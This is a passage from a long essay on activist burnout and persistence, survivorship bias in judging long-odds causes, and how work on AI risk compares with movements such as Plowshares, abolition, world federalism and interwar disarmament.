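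Research on burnout often leaves out activists who never burned out. Gorski and Erakat (2019), in *Racism, whiteness, and burnout in antiracism movements*, analysed interviews with 22 activists of colour from a sample of 30 racial justice activists. Gorski had found the 30 through social media posts and personal referrals, and accepted only people who said they had burned out. The interviewees could describe what they thought had worn them down, but activists who never burned out may have put up with just as much of it.

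Nobody has shown how much any single practice helps. *A Labor of Love* (Jordan 2022), a dissertation on burnout and retention, goes further and says that "we know hardly anything about activists' strategies of persistence", which is a little too pessimistic.

### Living and working together

The Plowshares activists faced unusually severe penalties. In their first action, in 1980, eight people entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania, hammered on parts of nuclear missiles and poured their own blood on documents. A court sentenced them to between five and ten years in prison. Anyone planning to risk such a sentence needs somebody to look after their children and pay their bills.

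The movement's leaders had already set up Jonah House, a community in Baltimore whose residents lived in voluntary poverty and pooled what they had. The sociologist Sharon Erickson Nepstad did fieldwork there between 2000 and 2003, followed by a mail survey and 35 interviews in the United States and Europe. There were 54 surveys, according to a Times Higher Education review of her book on the movement. She concluded that the movement had survived because communities like this gave activists emotional and material support, helped with family responsibilities, and made an unusual way of life seem reasonable. Activists could more easily keep believing that it was sensible to risk prison for damaging a warhead when they lived with others willing to do the same.

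Soviet dissidents got similar help from close friends, without sharing a house. The evidence that community helps is fairly consistent across these cases, but it comes mostly from groups that lasted. A close group can also keep its members committed to a bad plan, because being around others who believe in it makes it seem reasonable.

Nepstad distinguishes several reasons people stay committed to a movement, including a sense of obligation, affection for the group and what they would lose by leaving. Fear of that loss can keep people in a movement long after it has stopped being good for them. An exhausted member whose home, income and friends all come from the cause may stay because they have nowhere else to go. Researchers who count only the people who remain would record such a member as a success.

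Swedish activists tried to copy the American model and failed. *Strategic Changes and Cultural Adaptations* (Nepstad and Vinthagen, 2008) describes how the activists founded a community called Omega in 1989. Between 50 and 60 people moved to the area to join Omega or its support group, but the community collapsed over personal conflicts and disagreements about its purpose. In 1995 many of them set up an ordinary membership organisation, which eventually had 150 to 200 members. They wanted it to be radically egalitarian, and the movement appointed "vibes-watchers" to monitor the group's mood. Members argued about how to make decisions, how much time to spend on their own relationships, and whether talking to a weapons manufacturer was a betrayal. They suspended the organisation in 2000.

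The organisers of Trident Plowshares, a British group that opposed the country's nuclear submarines, settled its structure before they recruited anyone and told newcomers that it was not open to debate. People who disliked the structure presumably never joined. When Nepstad and Vinthagen wrote about it, the campaign had been going for about ten years and claimed more than 2,000 arrests.

Stellan Vinthagen co-founded the Swedish movement, so he saw its quarrels firsthand but wasn't a neutral observer. The British, unlike the Swedes, also had their own country's nuclear weapons to protest against. Still, it seems plausible that the British avoided a lot of arguing by settling the rules first.

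Gorski's interviews also suggest that conflict among activists is a serious problem. The 30 racial justice activists had expected a backlash from opponents and knew they tended to overwork. Bad treatment by their own side shocked them more, and many called it the main cause of their burnout. The activists of colour described white colleagues who belittled their work, refused to act when it mattered or took credit for their ideas. People may remember a betrayal by a friend more vividly than months of lost sleep, so the activists' rankings of the causes are not very reliable. Still, a group can't resolve these conflicts by encouraging its members to take more time off.

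### What shared rituals add

American Plowshares activists met regularly for "Faith and Resistance" retreats, where they discussed scripture and renewed their commitment. Rituals like these can remind people why they joined and reconnect them with others who have made the same sacrifices. Researchers can't easily separate the effect of the rituals from that of everything else the activists shared, because many who prayed together had also lived together.

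The Swedish activists kept the retreats but renamed them "Hope and Resistance" and added workshops on parenting, juggling and salsa dancing. Using blood in their protests worked less well. When one group used pig's blood at a weapons site, the smell made the guard dogs aggressive. The British activists who stayed closest to the American ritual managed only four actions in ten years. A ritual probably needs to express something its participants already believe, and the borrowed rituals meant little to most people in Sweden and Britain, which are largely secular.

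### Rest and self-sacrifice

Many activists feel guilty about resting. They often see looking after themselves as a breach of their commitment to selflessness, Gorski says in George Mason University's *Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among activists* (2016). It also reports that 77% of the activists in one study blamed burnout for illnesses, including pneumonia and cancer. These were the activists' own explanations, so they don't establish what made anyone ill, but they suggest that many people kept going well after they felt unwell.

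Urgency makes the guilt worse, because every day off seems like a loss if a disaster is close. Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka (2025), in *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*, interviewed five people and named one theme "The earth is burning", after the pressure the interviewees described.

Asking people for sacrifices may strengthen their commitment, as some sociologists think, because people who have given up a lot have a greater stake in the outcome. But it also keeps most people away. In Sweden, attendance at the movement's summer peace camps fell from 200 to 60 to 25 as the organisers demanded longer stays. Trident Plowshares let recruits choose how much risk to take, and most of those arrested paid a fine of around £50. New people also joined its coordinating group as others left, which spread the administrative work and gave organisers an accepted way to step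 down. The main danger of rotation is that a group loses experienced people as fast as it trains new ones.

Clarkson's return to the abolition campaign suggests that a long break needn't end a career. A movement that treats everyone who leaves as a deserter will find it harder to get people like him back.

### Keeping a small group alive

Sometimes a movement has little prospect of progress for years, even if its members are well rested. In such a period, called abeyance, a few committed people can keep the campaign alive, as they did for British abolition in the 1790s. Verta Taylor developed the idea in a 1989 study of the American women's movement between 1945 and the 1960s, when the press portrayed feminism as outdated and one popular book called feminists neurotic.

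Her main example was the National Woman's Party, which had 60,000 members in the last years of the campaign for women's votes. It had about 4,000 in 1945 and 1,400 by 1952, of whom only 200 were active. The remaining members had a single goal, an equal rights amendment to the Constitution, and a house in Washington where they could meet. They also had a devoted leader, Alice Paul, though she seems to have been very reluctant to share control.

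Party members helped bring about a presidential commission on women's status in 1961 and a ban on sex discrimination in employment in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The National Organization for Women led the revived movement, and four of the ten people who signed its original statement of purpose belonged to the party. This is good evidence that a small group can carry people and experience from one wave of activism to the next. But the study covers a single organisation, so it doesn't show how often such groups wait for a revival that never comes.

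The party's way of surviving also had drawbacks. Its leaders preferred a small elite and stopped state branches from expanding. In 1947 some members complained in a letter that Paul and her circle treated everyone else as "the commonfolk". The members who remained were loyal but isolated, and a more welcoming party might have had more allies when conditions improved.

### Goals within reach, and beliefs that survive defeat

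Trident Plowshares set goals it could reach without disarming a submarine. Its organisers wrote that activists arrested at the fence would not have failed, because the campaign was also trying to change public opinion. It won acquittals in several trials, and in 2007 the Scottish Parliament voted 71 to 16 against the British government's plan to replace the submarines' weapons system. Successes like these give people a reason to carry on, but they can also hide a lack of progress, as Britain still has its nuclear weapons after thousands of arrests.

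The American Plowshares activists needed such successes less. According to the Swedish activist Hasse Leander, they believed that the results of their actions were in God's hands and that their job was to bear witness to the truth. This belief, which Angelina Grimké had also held, helps explain how they could keep going to prison.

Leander thought most Swedes would consider trying something else if their actions achieved nothing. That made them easier to discourage, but they also avoided the weakness of Havel's kind of hope, which gives people no reason to change course.

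### Has anyone tested a remedy?

No one seems to have completed a randomised trial of a measure against activist burnout. Gorski's *Relieving Burnout and the “Martyr Syndrome” Among Social Justice Education Activists* reports interviews with 14 activists who used yoga, tai chi or meditation to cope. They said it had eased their burnout and made them more effective. But the study had no comparison group, and it probably missed people who had tried these practices and stopped because they didn't help.

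The most relevant measurements over time come from climate activism. Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026), in *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action*, surveyed 241 young people in Britain three times over a year. Some were activists or environmental volunteers, and the others came from the general population. In the first six months, the activists and volunteers gained wellbeing and social connection compared with the others, but their distress about climate change also rose. By the end of the year, that distress had fallen below its starting level, and some of the gain in wellbeing remained.

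This is encouraging for anyone who assumes that working on a frightening problem must make people miserable. But the participants had chosen their own groups, and the study did not measure burnout. Thompson and colleagues used information from the start of the study to adjust for people who dropped out, but this can't fully correct for activists who stopped answering because they were exhausted.

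In a much smaller study, *The paradox of action*, Geyton and Cole (2026) measured psychological distress and sense of meaning in life among 29 Black women activists in the United States, before and after about two months of activism. Their distress fell, but so did their sense of meaning. The study had no control group, so it can't establish whether activism caused either change.

Organisations offer many programmes for climate distress but rarely check whether they work. The review *Mental health and psychosocial interventions in the context of climate change* found 24 programmes run by organisations, none with a reported formal evaluation. *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People* (Fleck, Wasmus and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a randomised trial, though its purpose is to find out whether a larger one would be feasible.

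Researchers will also have to decide what counts as success. In *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress*, people who had received therapy talked about finding a manageable level of commitment, and some had cut back on their environmental efforts. Doing less could be what they needed to keep going for another twenty years, but therapy could also have made them feel better partly by helping them avoid the subject. Tracking their activism as well as their mood would help researchers tell.

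The best trial evidence comes from other occupations. *Developing Self-Compassion in Healthcare Professionals Utilising a Brief Online Intervention* found that healthcare workers who took a short online course in self-compassion reported less personal and work-related burnout than colleagues on a waiting list, and the improvement was still there a month later. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which tends to make the treatment look more effective than it is. Hospital staff can also see patients recover, whereas people working for a cause that is unlikely to succeed may see no results at all.

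### What AI safety workers do about it

Kat Woods, an AI safety advocate, thinks burnout and depression in the field usually come from a lack of hope, not from overwork. She has known many people who took weeks or months off and came back with the same problem. If she is right, neither rest nor a better work schedule will help much on its own.

She advises people to first work out whether their project has a realistic chance of helping, and to stop if it doesn't. If it's a worthwhile long shot, she advises them to choose an approach they enjoy, so that they get something out of it even if the project fails.

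Woods also suggests ways to tell whether hopelessness is causing depression or the other way round. A person who feels hopeless about most things, including plans unconnected with AI, is probably depressed, and the gloom about AI is a symptom. If someone has thought for years that the odds were terrible without feeling bad, and their mood then collapses, they should look for another explanation.

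These questions are sensible, but the answers can mislead. A depressed person who thinks about AI all day may well be gloomiest about AI. Someone who has lived calmly with an estimate for years may start to find it painful as the expected date gets close. Woods says that exercise, meditation and medication are unlikely to fix hopelessness, which is risky advice when the cause is so easy to mistake. Anyone who might be depressed should see a doctor before concluding that their hopelessness comes from the state of alignment research.

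She recommends spending more time with hopeful people, and perhaps asking hopeless friends to talk less about their despair for a while. She also tells readers not to abandon those friends. This warning matters because ACT UP's norm against despair left members isolated when they most needed company.

Woods relies on what she has seen among people she knows, and there appears to be no representative survey of wellbeing among AI safety workers to check it against. A researcher has invited people in the field to complete an anonymous questionnaire about stress and mood, but volunteers may differ a lot from those who ignore the invitation. It is therefore unclear whether AI safety workers burn out more often than people in other competitive research jobs, or whether fear of catastrophe is the main reason when they do.

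People in the field also disagree about what kind of help to provide. In an online discussion, Bene argued that AI safety should learn from academia, whose mental health problems are older and better measured. Bene wanted the field to fix how it brings people in while it is still young, because supporting people individually costs more with every new recruit. Another participant replied that academia has known about its problems for decades without solving them, and that people who think about catastrophe all day need support designed for them. The field could fix its hiring practices and still pay for some counselling, but without a survey it is hard to know where extra money would help most.

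AI safety already has counterparts to some of the older movements' methods. Its workers meet in person, as they did at the San Francisco picnic, and fellowships pay newcomers a modest salary, so few of them need anything like Jonah House. Chris Scammell and a co-author have compiled a list of mental health resources for the field. Research and policy work also offer many intermediate goals, such as fixing a flaw in a safety test.

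It is harder to find a counterpart in AI safety to Trident Plowshares' planned rotation of organisers, or an established way for people who leave exhausted to return once they recover. A fellowship or research group could provide both quite cheaply by setting fixed terms for its most draining jobs and keeping in touch with former staff.

AI companies offer far more material support than any activist community, and that makes leaving hard too. An employee whose salary, shares and closest friends all come from one company has strong reasons to stay, whether or not staying makes AI safer. Savings and some friends outside the industry would make it easier to judge honestly whether staying helps, and to leave if it doesn't.

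## Why remembered causes mislead about the odds

Most of the campaigners described so far won something large or left records that later made them famous. Many others did neither, and hardly anyone writes about them. Survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that succeeded or that people remember, can make a long-odds cause look far more promising than it is.

### How forgetting changes the odds

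Imagine 100 long-odds causes, of which 10 win. Suppose people later remember 90% of the winners and 10% of the losers.

| | All causes | Remembered | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Lost | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| Share that won | 10% | 50% | about 1% |

Someone who studies all 18 remembered causes will find that half of them won, which is five times the true rate. Reading more history won't correct this estimate, because the other 82 causes aren't in the books.

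Suppose the true odds of winning are 1 to 9, and people are nine times as likely to remember a winner as a loser. The odds among remembered causes are then nine times better, or 1 to 1. If only one cause in 100 won, the true odds would be 1 to 99 and the remembered odds 1 to 11, a success rate of about 8%. In both cases, forgetting adds about 3.2 bits on Yudkowsky's scale. Readers could subtract this bias if they knew how much likelier people were to remember winners, but they can't work that out because nobody can count the causes that left no trace.

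Occasionally we can see what the record left out. The *Chronicle of Current Events* missed sixteen protests in Leningrad in 1968, and we know about them only because officials kept count.

Ozzie Gooen was guessing when he told Linch that many moral campaigners never made it into Wikipedia, but one of his examples supports him. People who promoted atheism or religious tolerance in Europe before the Enlightenment had good reason to leave nothing in writing.

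### Samples that include the losers

The sociologist William Gamson looked for a fairer sample in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He randomly selected groups that had challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and studied 53 of them. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of its supporters, and whether those supporters gained any new advantages.

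| | Gained new advantages | Gained none |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accepted the group | 20 | 5 |
| Opponents did not | 6 | 22 |

Of the 53 groups, 26 won something for their supporters. That is a surprisingly good record, but many of the groups were trade unions or other organisations with limited aims. Groups that wanted to replace their opponents, rather than get concessions from them, did much worse. Gamson also took his list of groups from histories of American movements, so the sample could not include a group that no historian had mentioned.

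Gamson thought a group's tactics and organisation affected its chances. Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data in 1980 and argued that these made little difference. He thought groups with limited aims usually won eventually, and that the timing depended more on national crises such as wars and depressions than on tactics or organisation. Gamson disagreed, and 53 groups are probably too few to settle the question.

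In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

These are success rates for large campaigns, because Chenoweth and Stephan only included a campaign if they had evidence of at least a thousand participants. If police arrested the organisers before the first big demonstration, the campaign is probably missing. The Soviet rights-defenders would not qualify, since they were too few and mostly did not want to overthrow anything.

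Success rates also change over time, so even an unbiased average of past campaigns can be a poor guide to the next one. In 2020 Chenoweth reported that 65% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, succeeding 8% of the time. Governments had become better at dividing and discrediting protesters, and nonviolent campaigns had become smaller on average.

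Chenoweth and Stephan's data are also the source of the "3.5 percent rule", that a movement will succeed once 3.5 percent of the population actively takes part. Waging Nonviolence notes that Chenoweth regards the rule as a description of the past and not a prediction, and that others have found at least two exceptions. The rule is based mainly on resistance to regimes in the Global South, but climate activists elsewhere have used it to plan their own campaigns.

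Preference falsification is another reason not to treat 3.5% as a target. Many people hide their opposition and join a protest only when it looks safe, so a huge crowd may be a sign that the government is already weak. Organisers who brought out the same number of people against a strong government might still lose.

### Causes that never became campaigns

Both of these samples begin with people who had already organised. *Movement Emergence and Success* describes a study that began at an earlier stage, with 20 communities facing proposals for risky projects. The researchers chose places where most theories of social movements would have predicted serious conflict. Only one community produced an opposition movement, and it was short-lived and tame. That community had 24 of the 28 protests recorded across all 20.

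Suppose, for illustration, that one threatened community in 20 produces a movement, and that each movement has the same 49% chance of winning something as Gamson's groups. About 2.5% of threatened communities would then have a movement that wins something, but someone who studied only the movements would report a success rate of 49%.

The other 19 communities did not all have lost causes, since some residents may have wanted the jobs and others may have objected at a public hearing without protesting. But the figures fit Christopher Leslie Brown's view that the least likely step in British abolition was starting a movement. A person with an unpopular worry and no organisation should expect worse odds than the records of organised campaigns suggest.

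### Precedents for work on AI risk

In *AI Impacts' Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the research group tried to build a reference class for AI safety, meaning a set of past cases for estimating the odds of a new one. It looked for efforts with six features:

- The danger was unlike earlier ones.
- Well-credentialed scientists were not very concerned.
- The prediction was complicated.
- The response was useful for little else.
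- Those involved got little feedback on whether it was working.
- They began at least fifteen years before they expected the danger to arrive.

Some people had suggested that AI safety work had these features and that very few successful efforts shared them. AI Impacts pointed out that there might be few successes because such efforts usually fail, or because hardly anyone attempts them. Finding out which would require counting the attempts.

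The search produced four cases, all concerning nuclear weapons. Three were Leo Szilard's work: his patent, his campaign for secrecy and the letter to Roosevelt. The fourth was *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs, though AI Impacts was not sure that Wells had meant to reduce the danger. In the list, last updated in 2017, AI Impacts judged how well each case fit the criteria but not whether the efforts succeeded. Katja Grace's study suggests that the patent achieved little.

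Four efforts against a single danger, three of them by the same man, can't establish a success rate. The search also favoured warnings that proved correct. If an engineer in 1910 had spent years warning about a danger that never came, few people would have had reason to remember the warnings. Some of the criteria also fit AI safety less well than they once did, because many eminent scientists are now worried about AI and many people in the field don't think they have fifteen years.

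Supporters of protests against AI have looked for more recent precedents. One of them, who had joined such protests, wrote a series of short case studies to answer Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who argues that societies have almost never managed to contain a powerful technology. The author estimated how far protesters had raised the chance of various restrictions:

| Outcome | Estimated increase, in percentage points |
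|---|---|
| Britain adopts stricter climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Harvard cancels a solar geoengineering test in Sweden | 30–60 |
| Europe stops approving new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Countries ban CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its Soviet nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

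Most of these estimates are based on a few hours of reading per case, but the study of genetically modified crops involved 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians.

One reader found an error in the original method, which took 100% and subtracted the chance that the restriction would have happened without protests. An event that happened wasn't necessarily certain beforehand. If protests raised the chance of a restriction from 30% to 40%, they added 10 points, but the original formula would have put their effect at 70. The author corrected the definition.

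Another reader pointed out that hindsight can also hide successes, so the bias may not always make activism look more effective than it was. Once protesters have stopped a technology, people may assume it was never going to work, and a protest that wins quickly leaves less to remember than one that fails for twenty years.

A third argued that the protesters had not faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The author replied that German energy firms stood to make about €73 billion in extra profit from keeping their reactors open longer.

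A more basic problem is that the table includes only restrictions that happened. The author excluded the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, because they were defending their livelihoods. But without a comparable list of defeats, readers can't tell how often protests of this kind fail. A few real examples are still enough to answer Suleyman's stronger claim, because they show that restraint is possible.

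### Two causes that lost

The campaign for world government in the 1940s looked much more likely to succeed than Charter 77 ever did. After Hiroshima, many people concluded that nations with atomic bombs would eventually use them on one another. Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), which argued that only a law above nations could prevent war, became a bestseller, and Einstein recommended it. In 1947 several American groups merged to form the United World Federalists, led by Cord Meyer, a young war veteran.

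By 1949 the organisation had about 47,000 members. More than a hundred members of the House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution to make world federation a basic aim of American foreign policy. About twenty state legislatures had passed resolutions of their own.

The movement quickly fell apart after the Korean War began in 1950. Anti-communists accused the federalists of disloyalty, and several states withdrew their support. Meyer had already stepped down as president, and in 1951 he joined the CIA. A small organisation carried on, and in the 1990s it helped to coordinate the campaign for an International Criminal Court, which was a real achievement but far less than a world government.

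The federalists had capable leaders, respectable allies and considerable public support. They had built the kind of credible organisation that the Sentience Institute recommends to new movements. None of this gave them any influence over Stalin, whose agreement they needed. Someone studying successful movements could easily find the same strengths and conclude that those strengths explained the victories.

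Campaigners for disarmament between the world wars had even more support, and some early success. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. When about sixty governments met in Geneva in February 1932 to negotiate wider disarmament, women's organisations presented petitions with more than eight million signatures. Japanese forces had attacked Shanghai a few days before the conference opened. Germany withdrew in October 1933, after Hitler took power, and the conference petered out the following year.

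Arthur Henderson, the British politician who chaired the conference, kept trying to rescue it until shortly before he died in 1935. That year more than eleven million people in Britain completed the Peace Ballot, an unofficial poll, and about nine in ten supported an all-round reduction in armaments by international agreement. By then Japan had given notice that it would leave the naval treaty.

Besides failing, this campaign may have done harm by helping to delay British rearmament. In 1936 the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told Parliament that he would have lost an election if he had called for rearmament a few years earlier. Historians disagree about how much public opinion contributed to the delay. The Treasury was also worried about the cost, and most people who answered the Peace Ballot's question about using force against an aggressor were in favour. People who remember only the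 causes that won may overlook the possibility that a failed campaign can do more harm than wasting its members' time.

### When Prophecy Fails

The disarmers were at least right to expect another war. Other groups have made great sacrifices because of a danger that did not exist. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* discusses the classic study of one such group, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

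Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Psychologists joined her group by pretending to be believers. They reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, committed members kept their faith and began trying to convert others, which they had made little effort to do before. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy finds it painful to admit that it was false, and winning converts would make it easier to keep believing.

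Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used the researchers' own notes to show that much of this account was wrong. The group had been looking for converts for months. Martin believed aliens had told her to spread the news, and her follower Charles Laughead had sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. A few months after the prophecy failed, Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. The group dissolved, and she didn't defend or describe the prediction in 24 volumes of her later teachings.

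The researchers had also influenced what they were observing. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the expected rescue, he openly questioned Martin's explanation for the saucers' absence and walked out, leaving her in despair. He then returned and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message only after this. It said that the group's goodness had saved the world from the flood, and the book used it as evidence that belief had survived.

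Kelly concludes that "belief died", which is true of the prophecy but not of everything the group believed. Martin went on receiving messages from aliens for decades, and Laughead and his wife waited for another saucer in May 1955. Kelly replies that such beliefs were common among UFO enthusiasts and did not depend on Martin. It is still informative that her followers gave up the claim with a date on it while some of them kept vaguer ones.

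Research on other failed prophecies also has a survivorship problem, because scholars can more easily find religious groups that still exist. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that a failed prophecy usually ends the group. An influential 1985 review had claimed that groups tend to emerge stronger. Kelly found that two of the review's five examples of survival had fallen apart immediately, a third had lost many members, and nobody could verify what happened to a fourth. His own evidence comes from groups that somebody happened to study, so it doesn't give a true failure rate either.

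A movement that lasts for decades may be right, or its beliefs may be too vague for events to contradict. AI safety workers can't find out which is true of them by waiting for a predicted date to pass. As with nuclear war, a decade without a catastrophe would prove little, because it would be the most likely outcome even at Evan Hubinger's minimum estimate of 10%. To learn from experience, they would need to say in advance which developments along the way would make them less worried.

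### Which lessons the bias damages

The historical cases are least useful for estimating the chance that a new cause will win. Abolition and the revolutions of 1989 show that causes can win after looking hopeless, but not whether one in five such causes wins or one in five hundred.

Studying only the winners distorts advice about tactics almost as much. Suppose that 80 of the 100 imaginary causes had stubborn leaders, including 8 of the 10 winners. A historian who studied only the winners would notice that 80% had stubborn leaders and might recommend stubbornness. But 72 of the 90 losers had them too, which is also 80%, so stubbornness made no difference. The historian could discover this only by looking at the losers. A campaign strategist would therefore learn more from studying the federalists and the disarmers than from reading another biography of William Wilberforce.

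The claim that the work was worth doing depends less on who won. For example, anyone can assess Szilard's reason for circulating his petition without knowing what Truman did.

But survivorship bias also affects the testimony of people who say they would do it all again, because those who regret joining a cause seldom write its history. Philip Noel-Baker, Henderson's assistant at the disarmament conference, campaigned for the rest of his life, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1959, and published a book in 1979 arguing that the conference could have succeeded. A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, made the case for pacifism in *Peace with Honour* (1934), then changed his mind and defended the fight against Hitler in *War with Honour* (1940). Milne was already famous, so we know about his change of mind, but most people who change their minds just stop coming to meetings.

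AI safety is a young field, so most of the people who have left it are still alive and easy to find. Someone could interview them before the only accounts left are from people who stayed, and ask whether they regret the years they spent on it and what their families gave up.

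## Where AI risk differs from the earlier causes

Even a complete record of past causes, including those that failed, would be a poor guide to AI risk if AI risk is unlike them. The table compares the main cases in simplified form. Its last column assumes the outcome AI safety workers fear most, in which AI kills everyone.

| | Nuclear weapons | Soviet-bloc dissent | Abolition | AIDS | Warsaw archive | The Crow | AI risk |
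|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Unknown | No deadline | No deadline | Months or years for each patient | Months | Years | Perhaps a few years |
| Can failure be reversed? | Not after a full-scale war | Mostly | Not for those who died enslaved | Not for those who died | No | Partly | No |
| Are victims visible now? | Yes, from 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not of the main danger |
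| Is there a technical problem to solve? | Partly, in verification | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Who must be restrained? | At first two governments | One government in each country | Slaveholders and traders in many countries | Nobody, but agencies and companies must change | The German state | The US government | Several companies and governments |
| What do participants risk? | Careers, sometimes prison | Jobs and prison | From ridicule to death | Arrest, and many were already ill | Death | Their land | Usually money or careers |
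| Can anyone benefit from a late success? | Perhaps not after a full-scale war | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few survivors and later readers | Yes | No |

Preventing human extinction from AI has a deadline that abolishing slavery did not, because even a perfect law passed after extinction would help nobody. Thomas Fowell Buxton could reportedly accept a seventy-year wait for emancipation, since a law passed in the last year would still free everyone then enslaved. Many AI safety workers think they have less than fifteen years.

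Most of these causes involved irreversible losses. Katrina Haslip died too soon to benefit from her own campaign, but it helped other women. The Crow survived the collapse of their culture, whereas human extinction would leave nobody alive to benefit from later efforts.

Most of the people AI already harms are not victims of the danger that most worries AI safety workers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* mentions graduates who can't find jobs, women humiliated by fake sexual images and content moderators exposed to traumatic material. It also cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, observes that progress is also hard to see because nobody can watch the risk of extinction fall the way road safety campaigners can count deaths.

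AI safety workers may need both alignment research and widespread restraint. AIDS activists also needed a technical solution before a deadline, but they did not need every drug company in the world to hold back. The British Parliament could ban the British slave trade whatever France did, but da Rui and Fournes accept in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that one country or company can't solve the problem by pausing alone. Their organisation, PauseAI, campaigns for a binding international treaty to halt the development of advanced general-purpose AI. The world federalists faced a similar difficulty because they needed both Stalin and the US government to agree.

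### What a few more years are worth

Suppose a cause has a 10% chance of winning each year, independent of the other years. Its chance of losing *n* years in a row is 0.9^*n*, so its chance of winning at least once is 1 − 0.9^*n*. That is about 88% over twenty years but 27% over three. Two equally skilled campaigns could therefore have very different prospects just because one has more time.

Real years are not independent, because the same obstacles are usually still there the following year. Suppose a campaigner can't tell whether a cause is hopeless or has a 20% chance of winning each year, and thinks these equally likely. The chance of winning in the first year is still 10%, but extra years then help less:

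| Years available | Independent years, 10% each | Equally likely to be hopeless or 20% each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 24% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

Under the second assumption, losing is also evidence that the cause is unwinnable. The campaigner should lower the chance that it is winnable from 50% to 34% after three lost years, and to about 1% after twenty.

Failed attempts can also change the odds of later ones. William Wilberforce's defeats in the 1790s left him with allies and evidence he could use again. A failed campaign for AI regulation might do the same, or it might give AI companies time to become richer and harder to restrain. A victory may not last. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

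Extra time is valuable under either assumption, especially for a cause that has little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. If he is right, the value of a delay depends heavily on when it happens.

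### Paid by the companies they fear

The Soviet state sent Sergei Kovalev to a labour camp for editing a bulletin, whereas many AI safety workers receive good salaries and shares from companies whose technology they think could kill everyone. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, in the largest public offering in history. Employees with shares could gain or lose a lot of money depending on how well the company does.

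Others in the field have very little money. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years, according to da Rui and Fournes. Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

The atomic scientists are a closer precedent than the dissidents because they also helped build what they feared. But they worked for a government at war, and few of them stood to get rich from the bomb. Toby Ord is unsure whether they did more good than harm.

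Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends working at the frontier of AI as a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company can develop safety methods and attract good researchers, giving its rivals a reason to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices persuaded them to join Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

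Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks this is a bad deal because Anthropic's standards are far too low. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, made a related point in a survey that Transformer quotes. He said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong.

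If an employee leaves an AI company, the company will usually hire someone else, so the employee's counterfactual effect is the difference between what they do and what their replacement would do. This equally weakens the charge that a safety researcher is speeding up AI and the researcher's claim to be making it safer, because a replacement would do the same. The case for staying is strongest for people who use their position to do something a replacement wouldn't, such as refusing to approve a misleading safety assessment.

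Money makes it hard to compare AI safety work honestly with the earlier causes. A dissident facing prison had a strong incentive to decide that protest was pointless, whereas an AI company employee with valuable shares has an incentive to decide that staying helps, though the employee may still be right.

### Persisting in a mistake

Informed people disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, whereas there was no serious doubt that the Soviet Union jailed its critics or that AIDS was killing people. An AI safety worker who persists when success looks unlikely may be trying to prevent a danger that is small, or one that developers would have dealt with anyway.

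The people around them may make this mistake harder to notice. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who was fairly sure alignment would be solved by default. When he told other people, they asked whether he was really more than 99% sure and suggested he keep working for the remaining 1%. One reply to the post called his view a minority opinion, and another participant agreed that such certainty would be wrong.

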